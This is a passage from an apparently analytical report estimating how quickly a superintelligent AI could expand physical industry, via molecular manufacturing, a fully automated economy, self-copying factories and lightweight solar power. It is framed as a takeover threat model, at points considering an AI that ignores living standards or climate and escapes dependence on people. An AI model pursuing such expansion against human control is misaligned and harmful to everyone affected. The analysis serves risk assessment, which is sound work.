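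Supporters answer that a nanofactory would keep its machinery in a sealed vacuum and use very stiff parts. Jones replies that it would still have to bring in molecules from a messy environment without contamination, and that the surfaces of small stiff parts may rearrange themselves into unintended shapes. Blue and colleagues saw such rearrangement at 4 K when they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring sites and the remaining atoms paired up in new positions. However, bare silicon is well known for rearranging, and hydrogen-coated surfaces are more stable. The carbon pairs that Cowie and colleagues placed on hydrogen-coated silicon stayed in place for days to weeks, but this was at a temperature where almost nothing moves.

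The National Academies' 2006 review found the performance of molecular manufacturing hard to predict, but it also had doubts about the alternative, self-assembly. In a passage that the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, the committee accepted that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices. It doubted that simple self-assembly could make complex ones, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. Cells build complex machinery, but they use much more than simple self-assembly, including ribosomes that follow genetic instructions and enzymes that correct mistakes. So if Jones is right, a superintelligence would be more likely to build something like heavily engineered cells than diamond factories.

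### How far intelligence could shorten the work

Yudkowsky's route starts with custom proteins, which fit Jones's side of the argument, and ends with diamond-like replicators, which fit Drexler's. The proteins would form simple machinery, which would build more capable machinery from other materials, and so on for a few generations. Industry can already make proteins to order, so the first stage needs no new factory.

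The case for that stage has become much stronger. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says he has heard less of this since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Researchers can now also design new proteins that fold into a chosen shape. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for both achievements. They are good evidence that an AI can sometimes avoid a calculation that looks hopeless, since AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure from patterns it learned from known proteins, without simulating the atoms as they fold.

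Those patterns came from well over a hundred thousand structures that experimenters had determined over half a century, and from a very large collection of natural protein sequences. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable data, since the company's three papers together report roughly a thousand reactions, all on one material. Protein designers also rely on cells or chemical suppliers to make their designs, and they often test many candidates to find one that works well, but no existing machine can make an arbitrary diamond part from a file.

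Each later stage would also need its own chemistry. Proteins normally work in water, which would ruin the reactive tools for building diamond. The 2023 reviewer asked why a wobbly biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a precise microscope does, and how it would keep two such tools from fusing. Intermediate materials may solve both problems, but we can't identify them from success with protein design.

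A superintelligence could try to fill the gaps with simulation, but accurate quantum-mechanical simulation takes a lot of computing time. The most common method, density functional theory, typically takes eight times as long when the number of atoms doubles. The same doubling makes CCSD(T), a more accurate standard method, take about 128 times as long, and the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of atoms. High-quality calculations on quite small systems can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. At the usual scaling, going from 200 atoms to the 20 million in Drexler's smallest assembler would make a density functional theory calculation take 10^15 times as long.

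Nobody has shown that designing molecular manufacturing would take more computation than conventional industry can supply, though the computation involved has led some people to suspect that an AI might need computers that only molecular manufacturing could build. The design doesn't require simulating a whole assembler at the quantum level, because bonds break and form at only a few places at a time. Cowie and colleagues treat the reacting atoms with density functional theory and their surroundings with an approximation that takes less computation. A careful designer can also choose stiff structures and reactions with large energy differences, so that small errors in the calculation don't change the outcome. Meanwhile, ordinary chip factories would keep adding computing power.

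Accuracy is a more serious worry than size. Whether the Ottawa tool works depends on which of two bonds breaks first. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 eV for the bond inside the tool and 5.139 eV for the bond to the surface. By these figures, the surface bond should break and the tool should keep its carbon, but the tool released it more than nine times out of ten. A fuller simulation of the approach and retreat does end with the carbon on the surface, but Cowie and colleagues present it as a possible explanation for a reaction that already worked. A cautious designer without a laboratory might have rejected this tool. For the carbon version, the calculation gave a clearly stronger bond, 5.488 eV, and the tool behaved as predicted. In these two cases, theory predicted the result correctly only when the difference in bond strength was large.

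So some experiments seem unavoidable, and better thinking can't eliminate the time they take. Someone has to build the instruments, make the molecules, bake the silicon in a vacuum for hours and find the source of any contamination. The 2023 reviewer expected such bottlenecks to keep progress slow even with AI help. As critics of the review pointed out, that forecast covered roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, so it is weak evidence about a superintelligence. A few weeks of computing or laboratory work also might not matter much to a system that can wait.

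Suppose human researchers would need 60 years to complete molecular manufacturing, and a superintelligence could do all the thinking instantly. If a tenth of those 60 years is physical work that has to happen in sequence, the project still takes six years. If the share is one hundredth, it takes about seven months, and if it is one thousandth, about three weeks. Nobody has measured the share, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be close to the bottom of that range, while the materials scientist in *For FAI* expects it to be much higher.

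A superintelligence could reduce the share by choosing better experiments and running many of them at once. Parallel work helps less between the stages of Yudkowsky's path, because each generation of machinery has to exist before it can build the next, and each could bring a surprise like the one with the two bonds. Phoenix estimates that the final expansion to a full factory would add about 40 days, assuming no failures. A total of a few weeks would therefore require a faster final expansion than Phoenix planned and hardly any failures before it, which no experimental results so far support. Several years is easier to defend, if the later stages are possible at all, and would leave time for an AI to make extensive use of ordinary factories.

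## How fast could conventional industry copy itself without human labour?

Factories and machines already produce enough to duplicate themselves within a year or two, but people consume most of the output instead, mainly because a second set of factories would have nobody to staff it. The most detailed estimate of what would happen if robots and AI did all the work is Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), whose central result is that such an economy could double in roughly a year. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published the estimate as a series of forum posts, without peer review.

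### Why the whole economy is the replicator

A humanoid robot might assemble another from a kit, but it couldn't also smelt the metal, wind the motors and etch the chips. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar therefore expect a range of machines, spread across many factories, to make parts for one another.

Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. Without full closure, growth depends on an outside supplier. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 tonnes of each copy and has to import the other 4. Each imported tonne then yields 25 tonnes of factory. But 20 doublings would turn one factory into about a million, and the next doubling would take more than four million tonnes of imports. If the supplier can't keep up, growth stops being exponential. Measuring closure by mass also overstates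 how self-sufficient a system is, because the parts that are hardest to make, such as computer chips, weigh very little.

Human labour can be a missing part too. In a later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in twenty. Workers could move to that task and leave the rest to machines, so output could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a mild limit on growth, but it would leave a superintelligence dependent on people.

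### The fastest balanced growth

Binder's method is easiest to follow in an economy with two industries, using invented numbers. To make a tonne of metal per year, the metal industry needs half a tonne of machines. To make a tonne of machines per year, the machine industry needs one tonne of machines and a tonne of metal per year. A tenth of all machines wear out every year, labour is free, and nobody consumes anything.

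To make a tonne of new machines a year, this economy needs a tonne of machines in the machine works and half a tonne in the metalworks that supply them. A stock of 1.5 tonnes therefore produces two-thirds of its own weight each year. Subtracting the tenth that wears out each year leaves a growth rate of 0.57 per year, so the stock doubles in about 1.2 years. The economy grows this fast only when two-thirds of its machines are in the machine works, because with any other division one industry has capacity that the other can't use.

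For a real economy the same bookkeeping gives

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, and Dx replaces what wears out. Bx is all the equipment and buildings needed to produce x, so λBx is what the industries must add each year to grow at rate λ. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible λ and the mix of industries that achieves it. All industries grow at the same rate in this solution, which is why economists call it balanced growth.

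Binder takes A from the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He uses 398 industries. B and D come from official statistics on equipment and buildings, to which he adds roads, water systems and other public infrastructure. He assumes today's technology, apart from the AI and the robots.

The robots and their computers also count as equipment that the economy has to copy. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production. If it works nearly all the time at the equivalent of $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and repays its cost in six weeks. He also assumes that 10^15 operations per second match a human brain, a central estimate from a range that spans four orders of magnitude. A server with eight AI chips would then replace about 130 workers and would cost about $425,000, including its share of the data centre.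 (Binder says that it would pay for itself in about a week. At the $70,000 per worker that he uses elsewhere, it would take two or three weeks, which hardly changes the result.)

The table gives the doubling times in months as Binder adds one complication after another.

| Included in the calculation | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock staffing | Plants that never stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
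| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus doubled mining and fuel-extraction costs | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for buildings | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder's main figures, in the fourth row, are 1.2 years with round-the-clock staffing and 9 months with plants that never stop. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two, because robots could do maintenance quickly but equipment would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The last row assumes that people consume the amount that is optimal under a standard economic model of saving. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if half of all output is reinvested. An AI with open-ended goals would presumably consume little if it controlled the economy.

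The cost of robots and computing affects growth more than Binder suggests in his later article, where he writes that a tenfold increase would not have a significant effect. In his tables, if robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times as much computing, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing rises from 11 months to 18, before mining costs and delays. Growth is still fast, but its rate falls by about 40%. Estimates of the brain's computing power go beyond a tenfold increase, to around a hundred times the central value.

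### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy would take time to shift to the mix of output that grows fastest, in which construction would be about a fifth of output instead of a twentieth, and machinery about a sixth instead of a hundredth.

The two-industry example shows roughly how much a poor starting mix of machines slows growth. Suppose only a tenth of the machines start in the machine works. At first, the new machines are only enough to replace the worn-out ones, so the total doesn't grow. If every new machine goes to the machine works while the surplus metalworks wear out, the total takes about 2.9 years to double. By then the mix is right, and the next doubling takes 1.2 years.

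Binder's model of the real transition, which covers 71 groups of industries, behaves similarly. In it, electricity generation, the slowest of the important sectors to expand, would double in about four years and again in another two. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. Construction delays account for much of the first four years. Without them, and with plants running round the clock, the first doubling would take 2.4 years.

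Binder's model keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. An AI that didn't care about living standards could take over some of the capacity that now serves consumers, but the gain might be modest because much of the economy's excess capital is housing, which is of little use for making machines. When Binder allowed existing buildings and equipment to be scrapped for parts, with consumption still protected, the first doubling came at most a few months earlier.

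In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that robots would work the way people do now. An automated economy needs no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing them, the change he is most confident about, gives a doubling time of nine to ten months. AI could also bring average plants closer to the best ones. Factories could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year.

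American industry used more workers and less equipment for the same output in 1947 than in 2017, so with free labour the 1947 industry could have grown more than twice as fast. For each of 97 industries, Binder chooses the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with the other changes, this cuts the doubling time to about five months. His central range is four to eight months, with no new technology beyond the AI and the robots.

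The lower end of that range is shaky. It relies on an AI model's engineering guesses about how much cheaper each kind of equipment could get, and Binder says no measurements support them. He also didn't recalculate the effect of resource depletion for the new mix of methods. Nine or ten months seems reasonable for industry without offices and other human overhead, but five months is more of a speculative limit.

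### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar get about a year from much shorter calculations. They start by putting the yearly output of US manufacturing at $2.6 billion and the equipment and buildings it uses at $5.4 billion. They must mean trillions, since Binder puts the private equipment and buildings of the whole US economy at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing can't be a five-thousandth of that. The error doesn't affect the ratio, which implies that manufacturing takes about two years to produce output worth as much as its equipment and buildings.

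They treat this as a doubling time of two years. If new equipment started work at once and helped to make more, the doubling time would be 0.69 times as long, or about 1.4 years before accounting for wear. They argue that running day and night would outweigh the cost of the robots, and that better management by AI could make production grow two to four times faster. They therefore estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

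Forethought's other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. However, that price assumes factories already exist and last many years. Building new ones fast enough to double the robot population would cost much more, which stretches the estimate to between one and two years. Free AI planning and management might reduce it to about one year. Forethought puts less weight on this method and describes the whole note as rough.

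Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the US manufacturing approach, and he thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Both estimates also rely on official statistics about the same economy. Binder's calculation is the better guide because it covers the whole supply chain, including the mines and power plants that manufacturing depends on.

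### Designs for a self-copying factory

Some engineers have tried to design a replicator much smaller than an economy. In the 1950s the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants", machines that would live on sunlight, air and seawater and travel to a collection point for harvest. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he calculates that one plant would become more than a billion in 30 years if every plant copied itself once a year, a rate he assumed rather than worked out.

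A 1980 NASA summer study described a self-copying factory on the Moon in more detail. A 100-tonne "seed" sent from Earth would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and silicon, and use solar power to copy itself in about a year. The designers assumed that the factory could make at least nine-tenths of its own mass. The rest, mostly electronics and other parts that are hard to make, would come from Earth, so growth would still depend on rockets.

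In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt's paper "Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems" proposed a self-reproducing colony of specialised machines in the desert, which would run on sunlight and get its materials from ordinary soil and air. The colony would not need good ore, but the proposal assumes that the machines can separate common dirt into useful elements and do without most of the rare ones. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech* links the paper to a chapter in one of the physicist Freeman Dyson's books.

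The fastest estimate comes from the engineer Carl Feynman, in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) and a later comment on Binder's work. He describes a 50-kilogram metal shed, about a metre across, full of robot arms and automated machine tools. He starts from a machine shop with human staff, which he thinks could reproduce its own equipment in about a year. Running it day and night and using shorter-lived equipment both reduce that time, but the biggest gain comes from making everything five times smaller. Most industrial processes then run five times faster, and the doubling time falls to about five weeks.

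The same scaling law makes Drexler's tiny machines so productive, though Feynman shrinks things far less. Each product also weighs 125 times less, so he would use the miniature economy to build a full-sized one later. He notes that ovens and electric motors don't follow the law. His starting point is more doubtful, because a machine shop buys its steel and chips from other firms. Including the steel mills and chip factories would increase his starting figure of a year, and a chip factory can't just be shrunk by a factor of five. The basic idea still seems sound for ordinary machining, and Binder's calculation leaves it out because he keeps products at their present size.

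### Chip factories and supply chains

Computer chips are probably the hardest thing for an automated economy to make. Chip factories are among the most expensive in the world, and they need ultrapure materials and specialised tools. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to pass through the factory.

In forum replies under the name djbinder, Binder doubts that any of this would hold back an economy already arranged for growth. He argues that even on pessimistic assumptions, chips are a small fraction of the equipment the economy has to copy, and that it can build more chip factories if chips take a long time to make. He admits that he hasn't looked into this in detail and that a larger sector could contain a problem he has missed.

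Binder may underestimate the cost of chip factories. The official statistics on equipment cover only about 70 groups of industries, so he has to assume that a chip factory needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output as its whole group. His estimate is too low if chip factories need more than the average electronics plant. His case with tenfold costs gives some reassurance, since it would cover chips that were several times more expensive or several times worse. A superintelligence might also use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make.

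The calculation largely accounts for long supply chains, because input-output tables include indirect purchases, such as the steel in the trucks that carry ore to steel mills. But the tables record dollars rather than individual parts, and a factory can stand idle for lack of a valve that costs almost nothing. Binder also treats the US as a closed economy, which assumes that American industry could make the goods it now imports by American methods. These simplifications matter much more in the first few years than in the long run, because a large automated economy could build a second source for every critical part.

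A large power transformer takes about three months to build, but customers can wait years for one because the makers have a backlog. Binder counts only the three months, which is fair for steady growth, when the number of transformer factories keeps pace with demand. But an AI starting from today's economy would have to deal with the backlog first.

### Building time

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If equipment could produce its own value at rate r, but each new piece took a time T to start work, the growth rate would be the solution of

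λ = r e^(−λT)

With r at 0.8 per year and no delay, the doubling time is about 10 months. A one-year delay raises it to 17 months. Doubling r to 1.6 then shortens the doubling time only to 11 months, whereas without a delay it would halve it. At very high growth rates, the delay becomes the main limit, and more productive equipment helps less and less.

Binder's assumed delays are not especially optimistic. Builders use up materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and the six months he allows for buildings correspond to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Even if buildings took four years to construct, for an average delay of two years, the economy he models would double in about 17 months with round-the-clock staffing. Slow construction could therefore lengthen the doubling time from one year to about a year and a half,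 but not to ten years.

### Ore and fuel

Rapid growth would use up the best ore first. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, and would need 3.3 times as much equipment to mine each tonne of copper. There may be a sharper limit around 0.1%. Below that, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of held in separate mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract them could rise by a factor of a hundred or more.

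Needing more equipment to mine scarce metals would barely slow the first few doublings, because metal mining is a tiny part of the economy. In Binder's model, even a twentyfold increase in the equipment needed to mine copper and similar metals reduces the growth rate by only about 5%. Iron and aluminium are abundant and don't have this problem, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring if the wires are thicker. But Binder's estimates for individual metals stop at ten times the present economy, which is only a little more than three doublings away, so they don't show whether growth could continue at the same pace for ten or twenty doublings.

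Oil is a tighter limit. Binder estimates that the remaining recoverable oil could support roughly one doubling of the world's buildings and equipment, but not a fivefold increase. Coal could last much longer, and an AI that didn't care about the climate could burn it. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need far more equipment to produce the same energy. Replacing all fossil fuels with nuclear power, at the costs expected for 2030, would reduce the growth rate with round-the-clock staffing from 0.79 to 0.50 per year. Using solar panels with batteries instead would reduce it to 0.45.

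The headline doubling time of 1.2 years doesn't fully account for the switch to renewable energy. Binder doubles the cost of mining and fuel extraction to allow for both poorer ore and this switch, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. His growth rates for a complete switch are much lower, even before he adds delays. In a later article, he says that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one, which seems the better estimate for industry with today's methods and clean power.

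### Robots and automated factories in 2026

All of these estimates assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain. A forum user who reposted a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder would probably accept much of this, since he calls the prospect of full automation a question about technology rather than economics.

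The price of robot bodies is already close to what Binder assumes. He reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. The robots' abilities are much less impressive. AI-controlled machines can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to repair a blast furnace. Davidson and Hadshar noted in 2025 that the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

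Some factories come closer to running by themselves. The Japanese company FANUC has long used robots to build robots, reportedly for weeks at a time without supervision. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a more typical firm, which had been trying to automate its production fully for more than a decade. Robots loaded the machine tools, cleaned the parts and measured them, and the equipment often ran for six hours or more without help. But the firm still needed people, and some machines needed frequent attention.

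## How fast could solar power expand, and how far?

### Solar power in 2026

At the end of 2025, the world had 2,973 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026*, a yearly count by the International Energy Agency's research programme IEA PVPS. Installers added 698 GW during the year, about 40 times as much as in 2010. This increased the total by 31%. At that rate, it would double in 2.6 years.

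Other counts are lower. The International Renewable Energy Agency found 511 GW of additions and about 2.4 TW in total, according to pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). Part of the gap probably comes from how governments report large plants. Panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to alternating current for the grid. The inverters often have less capacity than the panels, so a plant looks smaller if its government reports only the inverters' capacity.

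All these figures describe output in full sunlight, and panels average far less over a year because of night and clouds. Solar panels worldwide generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is an average of 0.32 TW, or about 12% of their rated capacity.

Growth has since stalled. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new panels in 2026, down from the 634 GW it counted in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. New installations in China fell by 55% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031*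 (Infobae, 2026), and the IEA estimates that over 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money. It forecasts 3.6 TW of additions from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), or about 600 GW a year, which implies hardly any growth in annual additions.

Factories can already make more solar panels than the world installs. IEA PVPS estimates that installations would have to reach about 1 TW a year to use the existing capacity. An AI that wanted more solar power could start by ordering from factories that are partly idle.

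Commercial silicon solar panels are now just under 25% efficient, up from about 17% ten years ago (Philipps and Warmuth, *Photovoltaics Report*, 2026). An earlier edition of the report (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025) found that panel prices have fallen by about 26.7% with every doubling of cumulative production, and averaged about $0.13 per watt in 2024. If the trend continued until solar panels produced as much energy as the world uses now, about 18 TW, they would cost roughly 2 cents per watt. Extrapolating that far is risky, because the cost of raw materials limits how far prices can fall, and part of the recent drop came from manufacturers selling at a loss.

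A solar panel now takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, depending on the location. One reason is that manufacturers have cut the silicon in panels from about 16 grams per watt in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024. If all the energy from panels went into making more of them, the stock could double in about eight months. The actual stock is growing roughly a quarter as fast, so demand, money and grid connections limit solar power today more than the energy needed to make panels does.

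AI data centres mostly draw on the local grid, where solar is usually a minor source, and some operators have installed gas turbines on site. Across the whole US economy, fossil fuels met 83% of the growth in energy demand in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

### Why energy would be the slowest part to copy

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks which sector would hold back a fully automated economy. He starts from his leaner version of American industry, which has no offices and runs its plants nonstop. Using the same input-output tables as before, he calculates how long each sector's equipment would take to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use.

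| | Today's energy mix | All-electric, with today's solar panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payback time, electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback time, oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback time, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback time, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback time, computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 per year | 0.48 per year |
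| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

With today's energy mix, the energy sectors are only slightly slower than machine tools, but if electricity comes from solar panels, it is about twenty times slower than anything else in the table. Solar panels need more equipment per watt than a gas-fired power station because they collect energy from a large area, while the station's fuel already contains it.

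With a payback time of 1.6 years, the solar economy could grow at a rate of at most 0.64 per year, even if everything except electricity were free. The other sectors lower this to 0.48. Free energy would raise the growth rate of today's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth.

Binder's payback time of 1.6 years is longer than Philipps and Warmuth's, partly because the conventions differ. The usual method credits a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. Binder counts only the electricity, which is the right measure for an economy that has stopped burning fuel.

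### A solar system that lasts one year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. Binder applies his argument for short-lived factory equipment to panels, and designs a system that uses as little material as possible and only has to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Machines would roll it out over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The active part is two layers, each half a micrometre thick, of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through. Plastic sheets protect both layers, and thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture. The plastic sheets account for about half of the energy needed to make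 the panel.

At a sunny site, the average over day and night is about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. Binder assumes an efficiency of 25% and a further loss of a fifth to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Making the film takes 4.08 megajoules per square metre, so its payback time is

4,080,000 J / 40 W = 102,000 s, or about 1.2 days.

An economy also needs power at night and in places far from the panels. In each one-hectare field, copper cables would carry the current to a converter that raises the voltage for transmission. A converter built today would use silicon carbide switches, but good silicon carbide crystals grow slowly, so Binder chooses ordinary silicon and accepts a heavier converter. Aluminium lines on steel towers would then carry the power at 500 kilovolts.

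For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron oxide into iron and discharge by letting the iron react with oxygen from the air. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but they take less energy to build because iron ore needs so little processing. A battery usually takes several times as much energy to build as it can store, because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of any material can hold and also largely determines how much is needed to make it. Even iron-air batteries take 3.8 megajoules to build for each megajoule of capacity.

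| Part of a system with storage and 1,000 km of lines | Payback time |
| --- | --- |
| Panels | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and lines | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days |
| Total | 10.4 days |

The panels take longer here than on their own to generate the energy used to build them, because the system loses about a third of their output in storage and transmission. Building the equipment to move the power takes much more energy than building the panels to collect it. A system with storage but no long lines would generate the energy used to build it in 4.3 days, and one with neither would take 1.7 days.

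Batteries save energy on a 1,000-kilometre line. Without them, the line would carry nothing at night and a large current at noon, and the losses in a wire increase with the square of the current. If the daytime current follows half a sine wave, then averaged over day and night, its mean square is 1/4 of the squared peak and its squared mean is 1/π². The losses are therefore π²/4, or about 2.5, times those of a steady current that delivers the same energy. A line without batteries would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium to keep the losses the same.

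### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days include the energy that goes into the solar equipment but not the energy needed to build the factories that make it. Today a factory runs for decades, so the energy used to build it adds very little to each product's total. In an economy growing at rate λ, the average age of a machine is only 1/λ. If a machine takes M joules to build and makes n products a day, building it adds Mλ/n joules to the energy needed for each product.

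Take an aluminium smelting cell. Binder's design takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and turns out around 810 tonnes a year, which contain about 62 terajoules of embodied energy. The cell therefore needs nearly 16 days to process as much energy as it took to build. Smelting accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days of payback time, and multiplying the two numbers gives 46. Adding up the same product for all 36 processes gives 154, in units of days squared. The growth rate per day then satisfies

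λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1.

The solution is λ ≈ 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. At that rate, the factories nearly double the payback time, adding about 8 days.

Building and shipping also take time. Binder estimates that most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and that the hottest ones would take up to five because a furnace lining can crack if it heats up too quickly. Refining copper takes about a week, but copper accounts for little of the energy. For most of the equipment, the delay is a day or two, partly because a solar field that robots finish at sunset can't generate power until morning.

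| System | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On site, no storage | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, no storage | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km of lines, with storage | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that the factories are all close together. If each step in the supply chain added twelve days of transport and waiting, the doubling time would still be between about ten days and a month.

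### What nobody has demonstrated

Nobody has built this system, and several of its parts exist only in laboratories. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached about 28% efficiency, but no factory makes large versions of them, and no one has shown that a film this thin would survive a year of rain, wind and sunlight. The catalyst in Binder's battery has run for hundreds of hours, far short of the 8,760 in a year. He expects simpler catalysts to lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

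If the film lasted one month instead of a year, a system that doubled every two weeks would need only roughly 30% more of it, because most of the film in use at any time would be less than a month old. That would add about half a day to the payback time. Film that failed within a few days would increase both figures much more.

The factories are a weaker part of the estimate. Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to help design the system, to work out the lightest plant for each process and to estimate how long each plant would take to build. He compares the ten most important plants with the corresponding sectors of the American economy. Most are between one and six times lighter for their output, two are heavier, and local transport needs 19 times less equipment because its vehicles run around the clock. With equipment as heavy as today's, the doubling time rises from 13 days to 32 before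 delays, so even large errors in the factory estimates would leave the doubling time at a month or two.

A bigger question is whether the rest of the economy could keep up. Binder calculates an upper limit on growth from energy alone, and he says that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to copy because they have longer supply chains. His figure of 1.5 per year for growth with free energy also suggests this, since today's kind of industry would still take five or six months to double. Solar film could remove the energy bottleneck, but machines that double in weeks would also need new designs for nearly everything else.

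### How efficient a solar cell can be

A solar cell absorbs only photons that carry more than a certain amount of energy, called the band gap of its material. Photons with less energy pass through, and those with more lose the excess as heat. Stacking materials with different band gaps, each with its own junction, reduces both losses.

| Junctions | Approximate limit in ordinary sunlight |
| --- | --- |
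| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 68% |

Mirrors or lenses that concentrate sunlight can raise the last figure to about 87%, but they work only in direct sun and have to follow it across the sky. Fraunhofer ISE reports that, under concentrated light, laboratory cells have reached 47.6% and whole modules 38.9%. Without concentration, the record for a module is 34.2%, which Fraunhofer ISE (2026) achieved with layers of expensive semiconductors on germanium.

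Commercial modules are just under 25% efficient, so even reaching the efficiency limit for cells with unlimited junctions would less than triple their output, which is about one and a half doublings. Any further growth has to come from covering more land.

### How much land and material there is

Covering all of the Earth's land, about 149 million square kilometres, with solar power at 40 watts per square metre would yield about 6,000 terawatts (TW), more than 300 times present energy use. Losses in storage and long-distance transmission would reduce this to about 4,000 TW. Both figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if Antarctica and every mountain were sunny sites. The Sahara alone, at roughly 9 million square kilometres, could provide about 370 TW, or 20 times present use.

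Exponential growth would reach these limits quickly. Going from today's average solar output of 0.32 TW to 6 PW takes about 14 doublings. If each doubling took 16 days, this would take seven and a half months. At 2025's growth rate, it would take about 37 years.

Scarce elements would constrain expansion sooner. The table shows known reserves (deposits worth mining at today's prices) divided by the amounts Binder's system would need.

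| Element | Use | Output at which reserves run out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | Perovskite | About 60 TW |
| Iodine | Perovskite | About 70 TW |
| Tin | Panel layers | About 480 TW |
| Nickel | Mainly batteries | About 540 TW |
| Copper | Cables and converters | About 1,100 TW |

Some of these limits look avoidable. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder expects that designs without caesium are possible. Judging by his own figures, copper would become a constraint before panels covered most of the land, although he writes that it would not do so until then. Covering all the land would take about 5,300 million tonnes of copper, while known resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, total 1,500 million. That would be enough for a little over a quarter of the land, unless aluminium replaced much of the copper.

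The quantities also cover only the equipment in use at one time. The film lasts a year, so an economy that had stopped growing would have to recycle nearly all of its caesium, iodine and tin every year.

### Fossil fuels, fission and fusion

Binder focuses on solar power because he considers wind and hydropower too limited and sees practical problems with the other large sources. He thinks solar power, fossil fuels and nuclear power would all have payback times of days to weeks at the physical limits, so the choice between them depends mostly on building time and total supply.

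Fossil fuels have the advantage at the start because the equipment already exists and quickly recoups the investment in it. Known reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning them would release roughly 3×10²² joules, enough for nearly 60 years of present energy use. But if energy use grew at a continuous rate of 1.15 per year, which Binder calculates for an economy with today's energy mix, the reserves would last less than four years, or about six doublings. At 6 PW they would last two months. The carbon dioxide would drastically affect the climate well before the reserves ran out.

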